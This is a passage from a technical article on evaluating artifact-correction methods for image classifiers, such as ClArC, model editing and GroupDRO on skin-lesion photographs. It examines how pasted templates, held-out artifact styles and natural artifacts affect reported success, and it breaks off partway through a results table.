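The template can also influence a correction that was not fitted on it, through the choice of settings. ClArC methods in general require choosing a layer, and RR-ClArC also requires a penalty strength. Theory offers little guidance on either. Dreyer and colleagues call the choice of layer an open question. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune and warn that a poor choice can leave the artifact more entangled with valid features. In practice, researchers try several values and keep the one that does best on validation images.

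The range of candidates is often wide. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 penalty strengths for RR-ClArC, from 50 to a trillion. For *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues tried different layers. For band-aids in VGG-16, they chose the last convolutional layer for P-ClArC and a layer in the middle of the network for A-ClArC.

If the validation images contain the template, this search favours whatever suits the template. In the ruler example, a developer who compared the two directions on images with the pasted template would see 100% against 50% and keep the direction that removes only 20% of the steel ruler's effect. She could do this even if someone else had supplied both directions and she had never fitted anything on the template. If she then tested on fresh photographs with the same template, the direction would score well again because she had chosen it for its performance on that template.

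Dreyer and colleagues don't say whether the images they used to choose the penalty strength contained the artifact, but two details suggest that the images did. A penalty usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, so validating on clean images alone would tend to favour a weak one. For the hidden message in ResNet-18, however, the researchers chose a strength of 100 billion, and accuracy on the clean test images fell from 81.8% to 78.5%. They also mention using the validation set to measure how quickly their ImageNet networks reacted to the artifact, which requires images that contain it.

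This second leak is probably smaller than the first, because choosing among 22 strengths puts far less information about the template into the correction than fitting a direction with hundreds of components does. It is also easier to miss, because a developer can truthfully report that she fitted the correction without the test template.

### Do the measured directions show it?

If a direction fitted on pasted images captures the specific pasted artifact, it should match the effect of pasting better than a direction fitted on natural photographs does. Bareeva and colleagues published cosines that test this. They fitted one pattern CAV on pairs of photographs with and without a pasted artifact, and another on photographs that naturally contained the artifact and photographs that did not. They measured how activations changed when they pasted in the artifact, then averaged the cosine between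 each direction and those changes.

| Network | Artifact | Direction from pasted pairs | Direction from natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Band-aid | 0.406 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | Skin marking | 0.406 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection | 0.617 | 0.469 |
| VGG-16 | Band-aid | 0.588 | 0.482 |
| VGG-16 | Skin marking | 0.608 | 0.443 |
| VGG-16 | Reflection | 0.919 | 0.885 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.454 | −0.077 |
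| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin marking | 0.440 | −0.012 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 0.655 | 0.332 |

The direction from pasted pairs does better than the direction from natural photographs in all nine cases. In EfficientNet-B0, the direction from natural photographs of band-aids is almost at right angles to the effect of pasting one. But when the directions are taken from a linear classifier's weights, the natural photographs do better in four of the nine cases.

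Bareeva and colleagues expected the paired images to give a better direction than the natural photographs, because pairing cancels irrelevant differences such as skin tone. The natural photographs with and without band-aids may also differ in lesion type, which would be a larger difference. Every natural band-aid lies beside a mole, and the researchers do not say that they took the comparison photographs from the same class. If they took them from all classes, the natural direction would point partly from other lesions towards moles.

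The less favourable reading is that the direction has fitted the effects of pasting. The pairs share traces of blending, and each cut-out keeps its original position in the frame and covers whatever was there. Bareeva and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the green box, which covered the bird's beak in one of their examples. They expected using many pairs to reduce the problem, but averaging cannot remove an effect present in most of them.

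These cosines cannot distinguish between the two readings, because the measured shift also comes from pasted pairs. Bareeva and colleagues describe using a single collection of pairs both to fit the direction and to measure the shifts. The average cosine of a unit direction v with a set of shifts equals v · m, where m is the average of the shifts after scaling each to length one, so the direction parallel to m scores highest. The pattern CAV of the same pairs is the average of the unscaled shifts, which will usually point almost the same way as m. Its score was therefore bound to be close to the maximum, and a direction that captured real band-aids perfectly would still have scored lower if real and pasted band-aids had different effects. The figure of 0.406 mainly measures how closely the pasted shifts align with one another.

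Other results narrow the question a little. The researchers cut the pasted band-aids out of the natural photographs, so both directions rest largely on the same band-aids, and a difference in style cannot explain the gap. In VGG-16, the natural direction for reflections reached 0.885 without any pasting, so traces of the paste can account for only a small part of that shift. The software rendered the green box as part of the scene, leaving no pasted edge, and pairs still beat ordinary pictures by 0.824 to 0.563 in ResNet-18 and 0.779 to 0.345 in VGG-16, though only by 0.859 to 0.854 in EfficientNet-B0.

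Gaps of this size can therefore arise without any blending marks, which makes the researchers' explanation plausible for band-aids too. To confirm it, someone would need to measure the shift without pasting, for example by photographing the same patch of skin with and without a real band-aid.

### The same mistake with word embeddings

Language researchers encountered a closely related problem some years earlier with word embeddings, which assign each word a vector so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Embeddings also absorb stereotypes from the text used to train them. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its component along a gender direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They reduced the bias by setting the component along such a direction to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, which is nearly the same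 operation as P-ClArC. Any bias measured along the gender direction in those words afterwards is bound to be small or zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias in other ways. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used a standard algorithm to sort their corrected vectors into two groups without using the labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias of 88.88% of them, compared with 98.25% using the uncorrected embedding and 50% expected from guessing.

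The correction changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most relations between other words alone. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg measured this by counting how many of a word's nearest neighbours had a male or female bias. After the correction, this count had a correlation of 0.686 with the word's original bias, only slightly below the 0.741 before it. They argue that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's bias but "does not determine it".

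They found the same with a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2018. It trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in one coordinate, which the user can drop, and pushes neutral words to be at right angles to the gender direction. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy. Changing the training did not help because both methods relied on the same definition of bias.

The parallel with artifacts has limits. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the information was still in the vectors and that a later system could use it, but not that any system did. With rulers, we need to know whether the prediction changes, and a network may ignore information that a classifier could recover. Their tests also looked for the remaining bias in the same vocabulary, whereas a new make of ruler is a new exemplar. In both cases, though, a score measured along the removed direction gives very little information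 about what lies outside it.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the unwanted attribute, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this with a new classifier on what is left until detection fails. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which in a single calculated step erases everything a linear classifier could use. Bareeva and colleagues list both among the methods that could replace P-ClArC in an image classifier. They also cite Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), who showed that iterative projection can remove features the task needs.

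Both methods search more thoroughly than a single projection, but only within the exemplars they are given. In the ruler example, the first round removes the template's shift, which makes the template and the clean photographs identical. The next classifier has no difference to detect, so the procedure stops, even though the steel ruler still moves the score by 1.6.

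## What happens when the artifact appears in a style the correction has not seen?

In the three-axis example, the steel ruler still moved the score by 1.6 after the correction had removed the template's whole effect. A developer can use a held-out style test to check a real network for the same failure. She fits and tunes the correction on some versions of the artifact, such as rulers from two makers, and tests it on a version left out of both steps. She keeps everything else the same: the network, the clean test photographs, the ruler's position and size, and the pasting method. For each style, she measures the ruler's effect, for example as the number of correct answers lost when she pastes it in, and computes the share that the correction removes. If the share is 90% for the fitted rulers and 30% for the held-out one, most of the correction's success is limited to the fitted rulers.

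A held-out artifact style is new to the correction, but the network's training data may include many examples of it. If the training data includes none, the unfamiliar artifact can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the correction.

### The effect of style before any correction

The calculation needs a separate baseline for each style, because a network can react very differently to two versions of one artifact. Some of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate such text with cartons. ImageNet-W is a test set for measuring this shortcut, made by adding a half-transparent white watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The standard text is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, but other texts were also tested on an uncorrected ResNet-50.

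| Watermark text | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Chinese, numbers one to six | 6.1 | 22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| Latin letters, a to l | 5.5 | 4 |

The fall in overall accuracy varies tenfold across watermark texts. A correction that recovered 2 percentage points for every text would remove 75% of the effect of the Japanese watermark but only 8% of the effect of the standard one. Developers should therefore report the size of each effect as well as the percentage removed.

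The two columns also measure different things. Arabic text lowers accuracy more than the Chinese numbers do, but it hardly raises accuracy on cartons. The drop probably comes mostly from the text disturbing the picture rather than from the carton shortcut. The researchers suggest that text has a larger effect the more it resembles the watermarks in the training photographs.

They also trained networks to ignore watermarks, without using the test watermark in training. Each training watermark has a random position and font size, and a random string of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The test text is therefore new to the network, but the scripts and the method of overlaying are familiar. A less familiar style can be so unlike the training data that it leaves little to correct. English or Arabic text, for example, would make a poor test because it barely triggers the carton shortcut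 even before correction.

### Fitting on one texture and testing on another

The strongest evidence that corrections can carry over to new styles comes from *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021). Its running example is a classifier that fails on vehicles with wooden wheels. The researchers alter a photograph of a car to give it wooden wheels, then change one layer of the network so that it treats the wooden wheels as it treats the original ones.

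Bau and colleagues first developed the method for image generators. It regards the layer as a memory that maps inputs, called keys, to outputs, called values. The key k* is what enters the layer at the wheel's position in x′, and the value v* is what leaves the layer at the same position in x. The edit replaces the layer's weights W with the weights W′ that minimise

Σ ‖v* − f(k*; W′)‖, where W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

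The sum is over the positions the wheel covers, and f is the layer. The vector d is the main direction of the wooden wheel's keys, the matrix C describes how the layer's inputs usually vary, and the optimisation chooses the vector Λ.

In a linear layer, this edit changes the output for any input k by Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k), where dᵀC⁻¹k is a single number that measures how much k resembles the exemplar. Another wooden texture therefore gets the same adjustment, scaled by its resemblance to the exemplar. If the layer's inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable, the steel ruler would get only a fifth of the template's adjustment, as it did with P-ClArC. The algebra doesn't guarantee that editing will work on a new style, so experiments are needed to show whether it does.

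Santurkar and colleagues ran a large test of whether a correction carries over to unseen styles. A segmentation network found an object or background, such as wheels or road, in photographs from ImageNet and from Places, a collection of scenes. A second network redrew that region in one of eight styles, including wood, snow, gravel and graffiti. Of the three source images for each style, the researchers used one, picked at random, to make the exemplars and kept the other two for the held-out test.

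All the exemplars came from a single class, such as cars. The researchers divided the other altered photographs, from all classes, into 30% for choosing the layer and the training settings and 70% for the test. The images for choosing settings had the same texture as the exemplars, so the held-out textures influenced neither the fitting nor the tuning. The researchers also rejected any setting that cost the network more than 0.25 points of ordinary accuracy. Their score was

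% errors corrected = (N_pre(D) − N_post(D)) / N_pre(D).

D is the set of photographs that the original network classified correctly before they were altered. N_pre(D) is the number of altered photographs in this set that the original network gets wrong, and N_post(D) is the number that the edited network gets wrong. The score is the share of effect removed, with the effect counted in errors. If wooden wheels cause 60 errors in the original network, the score is 40% if the edited network makes 36 errors and −25% if it makes 75.

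With only three exemplars, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points in classes that had supplied no exemplars, and the improvement extended to held-out textures. The researchers compared editing with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues to train the network on the altered images and their labels. The improvement from fine-tuning also extended to held-out textures, but only within the exemplars' class. In other classes, fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed, and extra exemplars often made the results worse.

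A network fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels may learn to link wood to cars, because doing so can lower its training error. It would then recognise cars with any wooden texture, but might also classify a scooter with wooden wheels as a car. A developer who tested new textures only on cars would mistake this new shortcut for a successful correction, so a held-out style test needs to include several classes.

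The wooden wheel causes errors because it is unfamiliar to the network. It is not strictly an artifact like a ruler, which causes errors because training linked it to a label. The same two networks also found and redrew the objects in every image, which may have raised the scores on both old and new textures.

### A typed label and handwritten ones

Santurkar and colleagues also corrected a true shortcut. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. A note reading "iPod" makes CLIP label household objects as iPods. The researchers photographed six objects, among them a mug, a vase and a wine bottle, with no paper, with blank paper and with a handwritten "iPod" note. CLIP classified the objects correctly when the paper was blank, so the word caused the errors, not the paper hiding part of the object.

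The researchers then edited CLIP with a single exemplar. They pasted the typed word "iPod" onto an ImageNet photograph of a can opener, and used a copy with a white patch over the word as the original image. This one pair fixed all the errors that the handwritten notes had caused. A real photograph of a teapot with a handwritten note worked equally well, but a teapot was among the six test objects, so the can opener is the more convincing case. The researchers took the settings from the large texture study and did not tune them on the six objects.

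The test changed the object, the lettering and the way the word was added to the picture all at once, but it was small, with six objects and one word. Fine-tuning corrected many of the same errors, but only with particular settings. It also made the model associate the word "iPod" with the class used for fine-tuning, or made it worse at recognising real iPods, or both.

One synthetic exemplar also helped with snow. The researchers replaced the road in a photograph of a police van with a snow texture and edited VGG-16 to treat snowy road as road. On real photographs of seven other classes in snow, with about 20 pictures for most classes, the edit lowered the error rate and fine-tuning did not. The edit slightly reduced accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, from 92.3% to 91.1%, which is three fewer images classified correctly.

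### Gains that shrink on dissimilar images

Work on image corruptions is less encouraging. Corruptions are changes such as noise, blur and fog that leave the content of a picture recognisable. Researchers try to make networks robust to them by training on randomly altered images, which is called augmentation. The corruptions in the test should be new to the network, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined how new they are in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

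They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested them on pictures with motion blur. None of the training alterations was a blur, but geometric alterations such as shifts improved accuracy considerably, while colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like motion blur when overlaid, so the training images included this effect even though blur was not on the list of alterations. Similarly, a ruler from another maker may be treated as a held-out style but still resemble the rulers used in the correction.

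Mintun and colleagues then built a test set to differ from the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. From 30 candidate corruptions, they chose ten that produced network activations far from the benchmark's. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1% on the benchmark and 57.7% on the new one. The table gives the reduction in those error rates for four kinds of augmentation.

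| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C (points) | Reduction on the dissimilar set (points) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on the benchmark, but AugMix kept more of its gain on unfamiliar corruptions. Patch Gaussian only adds noise to square patches, and the benchmark includes several kinds of noise. AugMix combines many different alterations.

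The averages still overstate the benefit of some methods. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment would have an error rate of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network. AugMix would still be modestly better, at 54.3%. The new set does not seem harder in general, because five robust networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on it.

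The figures show that two methods with the same score on familiar alterations can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. They can't be used to predict how much a ruler correction would lose, because corruptions vary far more than rulers do and are not shortcuts.

### Measuring how similar two sets of exemplars are

To explain these results, Mintun and colleagues measured how close the training alterations were to the test corruption. They call this measure the Minimal Sample Distance and calculate it in four steps.

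1. Train a network with only standard augmentation, and use the activations f̂ of its last hidden layer.
2. Apply an alteration t to a fixed set of 100 images x and average the change in activations: f(t) = mean of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].
3. Do this for 100 random versions of the test corruption, and average the results into one vector.
4. Do it for 100,000 random training alterations, and measure the straight-line distance from each vector to that average. The smallest distance is the result.

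The researchers take the smallest distance because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise made up almost none of the mixture. The smallest distance stayed low too, whereas the distance between the averages grew steadily. They also trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. The rank correlation between the Minimal Sample Distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 benchmark corruptions, and brightness was one of the exceptions.

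For a pasted ruler, the shift f(t) is the mean activation with the ruler minus the mean without it. This is the unnormalized artifact direction from paired images, so a developer could apply Minimal Sample Distance to exemplars. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the correction used a white plastic ruler with a shift of (4, 0) and a wooden ruler with a shift of (3, 3). A yellow plastic ruler with a shift of (4, 1) lies 1.0 from the white ruler and 2.2 from the wooden one, so its Minimal Sample Distance is 1.0. A steel ruler with a shift of (0, 4) lies 5.7 and 3.2 from them, so its distance is 3.2, which makes it the more demanding test.

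The measure was not designed for this purpose, and it probably works best for retraining on pasted images, where a single similar exemplar can help. The pattern CAV averages its exemplars, so one similar ruler among fifty would hardly change the direction. Projection also ignores the length of a shift, so P-ClArC completely removes rulers with shifts of (2, 0) and (4, 0) using the same direction, even though they lie 2 apart. For such methods, the cosine between the artifact direction and the new ruler's shift may be more informative.

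### Styles that the network has learned separately

A network's training data may contain several styles of an artifact, and the network may learn to use each one. A correction that covers only some of these styles leaves the network relying on the others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a closely related problem, in which a correction covers only some of a network's shortcuts. The correction retrains the network on images edited so that the covered features appear at random and no longer correlate with the label.

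Alavi's theory concerns a simplified linear model. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has the strength s = log(p / (1 − p)). For pictures whose genuine feature is intact, the corrected model gives the right answer exactly when

M = s_genuine + Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that disagree)

is positive. In one of Alavi's examples, the genuine feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Take a picture in which only the 88% shortcut disagrees. Before any correction, M is about 2.7 and the answer is right. Covering the 95% shortcut lowers M to −0.2, and the answer becomes wrong, because the stronger shortcut had been outvoting the weaker one. Covering both raises M to 1.8. Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures, although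 it can lower accuracy on other groups.

Alavi ran an experiment with real networks that is closer to the problem of styles. It added eight artificial marks, each matching the label 95% of the time, to small pictures of cats and dogs, and then covered four of the marks. The covered marks included a black or white patch in one corner, while a yellowish or bluish patch in another corner was left uncovered. On pictures where only uncovered marks disagreed with the label, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. The network had stopped using the four covered marks and relied on the other four, including the colored patch.

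The second patch predicted the label independently of the first, although a person might count the two as styles of one artifact. The result therefore applies to a style that helped the network predict the label in training, such as a steel ruler that often appeared beside melanomas. It does not show what would happen with a make of ruler that was absent from the training data.

The experiment also shows how a held-out style test could miss the problem. When a single uncovered mark disagreed with the label, the remaining marks outweighed it and accuracy did not fall significantly. In the uncorrected network, randomising any one mark changed at most 1.3% of the predictions. A search based on changed predictions found none of the eight marks in three of five runs, while a search based on the size of the change in the network's output found all eight in every run. A developer should therefore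 record how much the score changes, even if the predicted class stays the same.

Alavi also considers editing only half of the training images. A feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time then agrees about 70% of the time overall, and its strength falls from 2.2 to about 0.85 instead of to zero. In this model, edited and unedited images look alike, so it does not cover the case where all the unedited images contain steel rulers. A network could then tell steel rulers from other makes and might keep its full reliance on steel.

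The best results in the paper come from edits that closely match the test. One benchmark shows birds on land or water backgrounds with a watermark whose position varies but whose wording is the same in training, correction and test. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.5% before correction. It rose to 98.0% when Alavi used the operations that had built the benchmark, and to 78.9% with edits from an image generator. Most of this gap arose because the generator often failed to change the background and its edits never changed the watermark, rather than because of style. Still, the 98.0% was measured with only one watermark wording, and accuracy could be lower with others.

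### What separates the cases that carried over from those that did not

A correction may carry over to styles that the network represents in much the same way as the exemplars, which would explain these results. Mintun and colleagues measured this for corruptions, but for the other experiments it is conjecture. Wooden textures share a grain and a range of colours, so they probably shift the activations in similar ways. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and typed and handwritten words would often have had similar captions, so training would have led CLIP to represent them alike. Alavi's two patches differed in colour and position and varied independently, so nothing in training led the network to treat them as one feature. If this is right, how similar two artifacts look to a person is a poor guide to whether a correction will carry over. Two small coloured patches look more alike than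 typed letters on a can opener and a handwritten note on a vase, but only the correction for the letters carried over.

The harm probably also depends on the network's training data. The watermark results suggest that a style unlike anything in those data triggers the shortcut only weakly, so failing to correct for it does limited harm. A style that is common in the training data but missing from the exemplars is more dangerous, because the network has had many chances to learn it. A developer who needs held-out rulers should therefore search the training photographs before buying a new make.

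Editing may have carried over to other classes when fine-tuning did not because only fine-tuning uses class labels. An editing exemplar specifies what a layer should output for the altered object, whereas fine-tuning can teach the network to link the object with the label. P-ClArC doesn't use class labels either, so it may also carry over between classes. Whether it works on a new make of ruler would still depend on how closely the shift that ruler causes matches the artifact direction, and on how later layers respond to the part of the shift that P-ClArC doesn't remove.

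## What do naturally occurring artifacts show that pasted ones cannot?

Testing with a held-out ruler pasted into a photograph changes the ruler but repeats the pasting process used for the correction. Photographs of skin that really had a ruler or band-aid beside the lesion lack the soft edges and other traces that pasting leaves. Bareeva and colleagues tested the same corrected networks on both kinds of photograph. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, before and after P-ClArC. Every photograph in the pasted set has a blended-in reflection.

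| Network | Pasted reflections | Natural artifacts | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1 → 56.8 | 78.6 → 76.8 | 79.5 → 63.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 50.1 → 45.1 | 80.4 → 80.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 → 51.7 | 83.9 → 60.7 | 85.3 → 51.5 |

In VGG-16, the correction seems to have removed only the template: accuracy rose by 36.7 points on pasted reflections but fell by 1.8 points on natural artifacts. In the other two networks, accuracy fell even on pasted reflections, so there was no gain to carry over to natural artifacts. The losses on clean photographs also suggest that P-ClArC damaged features the networks need, which could hide a benefit on natural artifacts.

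Even without such damage, the VGG-16 contrast would not prove that the correction works only on the template, partly because the two sets contain different artifacts. The pasted set has only reflections, while the natural set mixes reflections with band-aids and skin markings, and the researchers give no separate score for natural reflections.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the artifact in natural photographs mostly appears with the label it suggests, as band-aids do with moles. If this is true of 80% of the natural photographs, a network that looks only at the artifact would score 80%. A perfect correction would make the network judge by the lesion alone, and VGG-16 classifies about 80% of clean photographs correctly. The score on natural photographs would therefore be about 80% before and after the correction, the same as if the correction had done nothing.

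Artifact relevance doesn't depend on the labels. In VGG-16, P-ClArC reduced it by 54% on pasted reflections (from 46.3% to 21.1%) but by only 17% on natural artifacts (from 18.3% to 15.1%). This is better evidence than the accuracies are that the correction worked mainly on the pasted version, but it is not conclusive, because the mix of artifacts differs here too and some relevance may fall inside the mask even when the network ignores the artifact. The gap between the reductions on pasted and natural artifacts was smaller in ResNet-18 (21% against 10%) and almost absent in EfficientNet-B0 (13% against 12%).

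### How many natural photographs, and of what?

Bareeva and colleagues don't give the size of the natural set, but the scores suggest it. Every natural accuracy in their results, including those for the reactive versions of the correction, is a multiple of 1/56 after rounding. For example, 76.8% is 43/56 and 78.6% is 44/56. Since 56 is the smallest number that fits them all, the set probably contains about 56 photographs. The standard error of a single score is then

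√(0.786 × 0.214 / 56) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. The fall in VGG-16 amounts to one photograph.

Comparing the same photographs before and after correction is more precise than comparing two separate samples, so EfficientNet-B0's drop from 47 correct answers to 34 is harder to dismiss. The uncorrected network made only nine mistakes, so the correction could have fixed at most nine answers and spoiled at most 22. Even if all 31 of those answers changed, the net loss of 13 would be 2.3 times the spread expected from chance, √31 ≈ 5.6.

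After P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 of 8.5% on clean photographs, which is consistent with calling every picture a mole. For one class, F1 combines the share of the network's positive answers that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds. If a network calls every picture a mole and a share p of them are moles, its accuracy is p, its F1 for moles is 2p/(1 + p), and its F1 for every other class is zero. With p = 0.515 and eight classes, the average F1 is 0.085. The scores on the pasted photographs, 51.7% and 8.5%, also fit this pattern.

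On the natural photographs, the corrected EfficientNet-B0 had 60.7% accuracy and an F1 of 18.9%. A network that always answers "mole" would get the same scores on a set with 34 moles and 22 lesions from three other classes, assuming the researchers averaged F1 equally over the classes. Three pairs of numbers fit this inference, so the corrected network probably called nearly every lesion a mole. If so, a network could get 60.7% accuracy on these photographs without being able to tell lesions apart.

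The set of natural artifacts is also too small to rank corrections. In VGG-16, P-ClArC scored best on pasted reflections, with 56.8%, and worst on natural artifacts, with 76.8%. The reactive version that requires both an associated class and a detected artifact scored 27.4% on the pasted set and 83.9% on the natural one. This reversal would matter a lot in a larger set, but here the two methods differ by only four photographs on natural artifacts.

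### Photographs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A developer can avoid the label problem by separately scoring natural photographs in which the artifact appears with the opposite label. If rulers usually accompany melanomas in training, she needs photographs of moles beside rulers. A network that relies on the ruler will tend to get these wrong, and a working correction should reduce those errors. Photographs with the usual label can't show the improvement, and averaging the two groups hides it. ISIC 2019 has no opposite-label photographs with band-aids, so she would have to find those elsewhere.

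Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, applied this idea to a whole dataset by building "trap sets". They divided the photographs so that real artifacts went with the diagnosis as strongly as possible in training and in the opposite direction in the test, rather than dividing them at random. For example, if rulers were associated with melanomas in the training set, they would be associated with benign lesions in the test set. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the correction methods of the time were "not ready to solve the bias issue" in skin lesion models.

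In 2022, Bissoto and three co-authors made the strength of the trap adjustable from 0 to 1. This number is the probability that a photograph is placed by the trap procedure instead of at random. The task was to separate melanomas from benign lesions, using 12,360 ISIC 2019 photographs for training and 6,182 for testing. The procedure covered seven kinds of artifact, and the table shows how strongly five of them correlated with melanoma.

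| Artifact | Factor 0, training | Factor 0, test | Factor 1, training | Factor 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Dark corners | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Ink | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Patches on the skin | −0.138 | −0.149 | −0.062 | −0.319 |

The trap works for rulers, dark corners, ink, hair and gel borders. It does not work for gel bubbles, whose correlation with the diagnosis hardly changes between the training and test halves, or for patches, the category closest to band-aids. Patches are associated with benign lesions in both halves, and more strongly in the test half, so a network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion does better on the test. This is probably because a trap set can only rearrange existing combinations of artifact and diagnosis, and the collection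 has too few melanomas with patches to create the opposite pattern.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5. At full strength, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.58. The correction was GroupDRO, a training method that minimises

max over groups e of the average loss in group e,

instead of the average loss over all photographs. Each group had one diagnosis and one combination of artifacts, such as benign lesions with rulers and dark corners. More than 90 of the 256 possible groups had photographs in the training data. Because the method concentrates on the group with the highest loss, a network can't do well by using rulers for the majority and failing on the exceptions. GroupDRO raised the AUC to 0.68.

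The best result, 0.74, also used NoiseCrop, a test-time step that replaces everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. This removes real artifacts, which is roughly the reverse of pasting them in. NoiseCrop helped the uncorrected network even more, raising its score from 0.58 to over 0.72 without any other correction. So that network had learned valid signs of melanoma despite the strong bias, but visible artifacts overrode them. Adding GroupDRO to NoiseCrop raised the score by about 0.02.

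### Four outside collections

A trap test still uses photographs from the training collection, which come from the same clinics and show the same kinds of ruler. The researchers therefore tested their networks on four other sets. PH2 has 200 photographs and, like the training data, shows dark corners. PAD-UFES-20 has 531, taken with smartphones, and shows ink markings. The last two sets come from Derm7pt, which has 872 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope) and 839 ordinary clinical ones. Dark corners are rare in Derm7pt, and its rulers differ in style from those in the training data.

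GroupDRO without NoiseCrop improved results on PH2 at every strength of training bias. The full pipeline improved results consistently only on PAD-UFES-20. On the Derm7pt photographs taken through a dermatoscope, the network performed better without correction. Based on these results, the paper claims that correction helped only where the test artifacts resembled those in training.

GroupDRO also improved results on the clinical Derm7pt photographs when the training bias was high, although the researchers class that set among those with different artifacts. The corrected networks therefore beat the ordinary one on three of the four sets in biased training, not two. The link with artifact similarity is the researchers' hypothesis, and the sets also differ in camera, patients and mix of lesions. Because the researchers had artifact labels for Derm7pt, they could have tested the hypothesis more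 directly by scoring photographs with and without rulers separately and checking whether the correction fails mainly on those with rulers.

NoiseCrop had helped every network on the trap sets, but it lowered performance on three of the outside collections. The researchers suspect that the backgrounds in those collections contained other weak clues the networks could use, which would make the scores without NoiseCrop too optimistic. This is plausible given a result in the slides for Bissoto's 2020 work, where networks that saw only the skin around the lesion scored 77.3% on ISIC photographs, against 86.3% with the whole photograph. Pasted artifacts can't reveal clues of this kind, because nobody knows what to paste.

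### The same lesions with and without markings

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) uses two "unlearning" techniques to try to remove the influence of surgical markings and rulers. Both train a second classifier to recognise the artifact from the network's internal features, and train the network to change those features so that the second classifier fails. The techniques need artifact labels but no cut-outs, so the correction uses no pasted templates.

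Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that they mitigated both biases, which Winkler and colleagues had demonstrated in earlier clinical studies. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also cite an AUC of 0.969 on lesions without surgical markings as motivation for their work. That figure describes the uncorrected network in the earlier work, so it does not measure the success of unlearning.

The earlier work tested the network on the same lesions with markings present, so each lesion serves as its own comparison, as in a pasted test. Neither the 56 natural photographs nor the trap sets have this advantage. If the markings are real ink and the developer photographs the lesion with and without the ink, there is also no pasted edge. The two photographs will still vary in ordinary ways, such as lighting or angle, but she could estimate that variation by photographing some lesions twice without ink.

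### Group scores for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender scored the ClArC methods separately on each combination of class and misleading feature, so the opposite-label photographs have their own score. They report the average accuracy over the four groups and the accuracy in the worst one. They generated the background brightness in a set of simple squares and added a watermark of varying opacity to portraits. The other three misleading features occurred naturally: a person's gender in a test for blond hair, the colour of tissue slides from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles in a test for their maturity.

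Every feature except the follicles had two versions of the data. In the symmetric version, the feature matched its usual class in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half the pictures of one class and almost none of the other. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, when the corrections used the true labels for the misleading feature.

| Misleading feature | Version | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
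|---|---|---|---|---|
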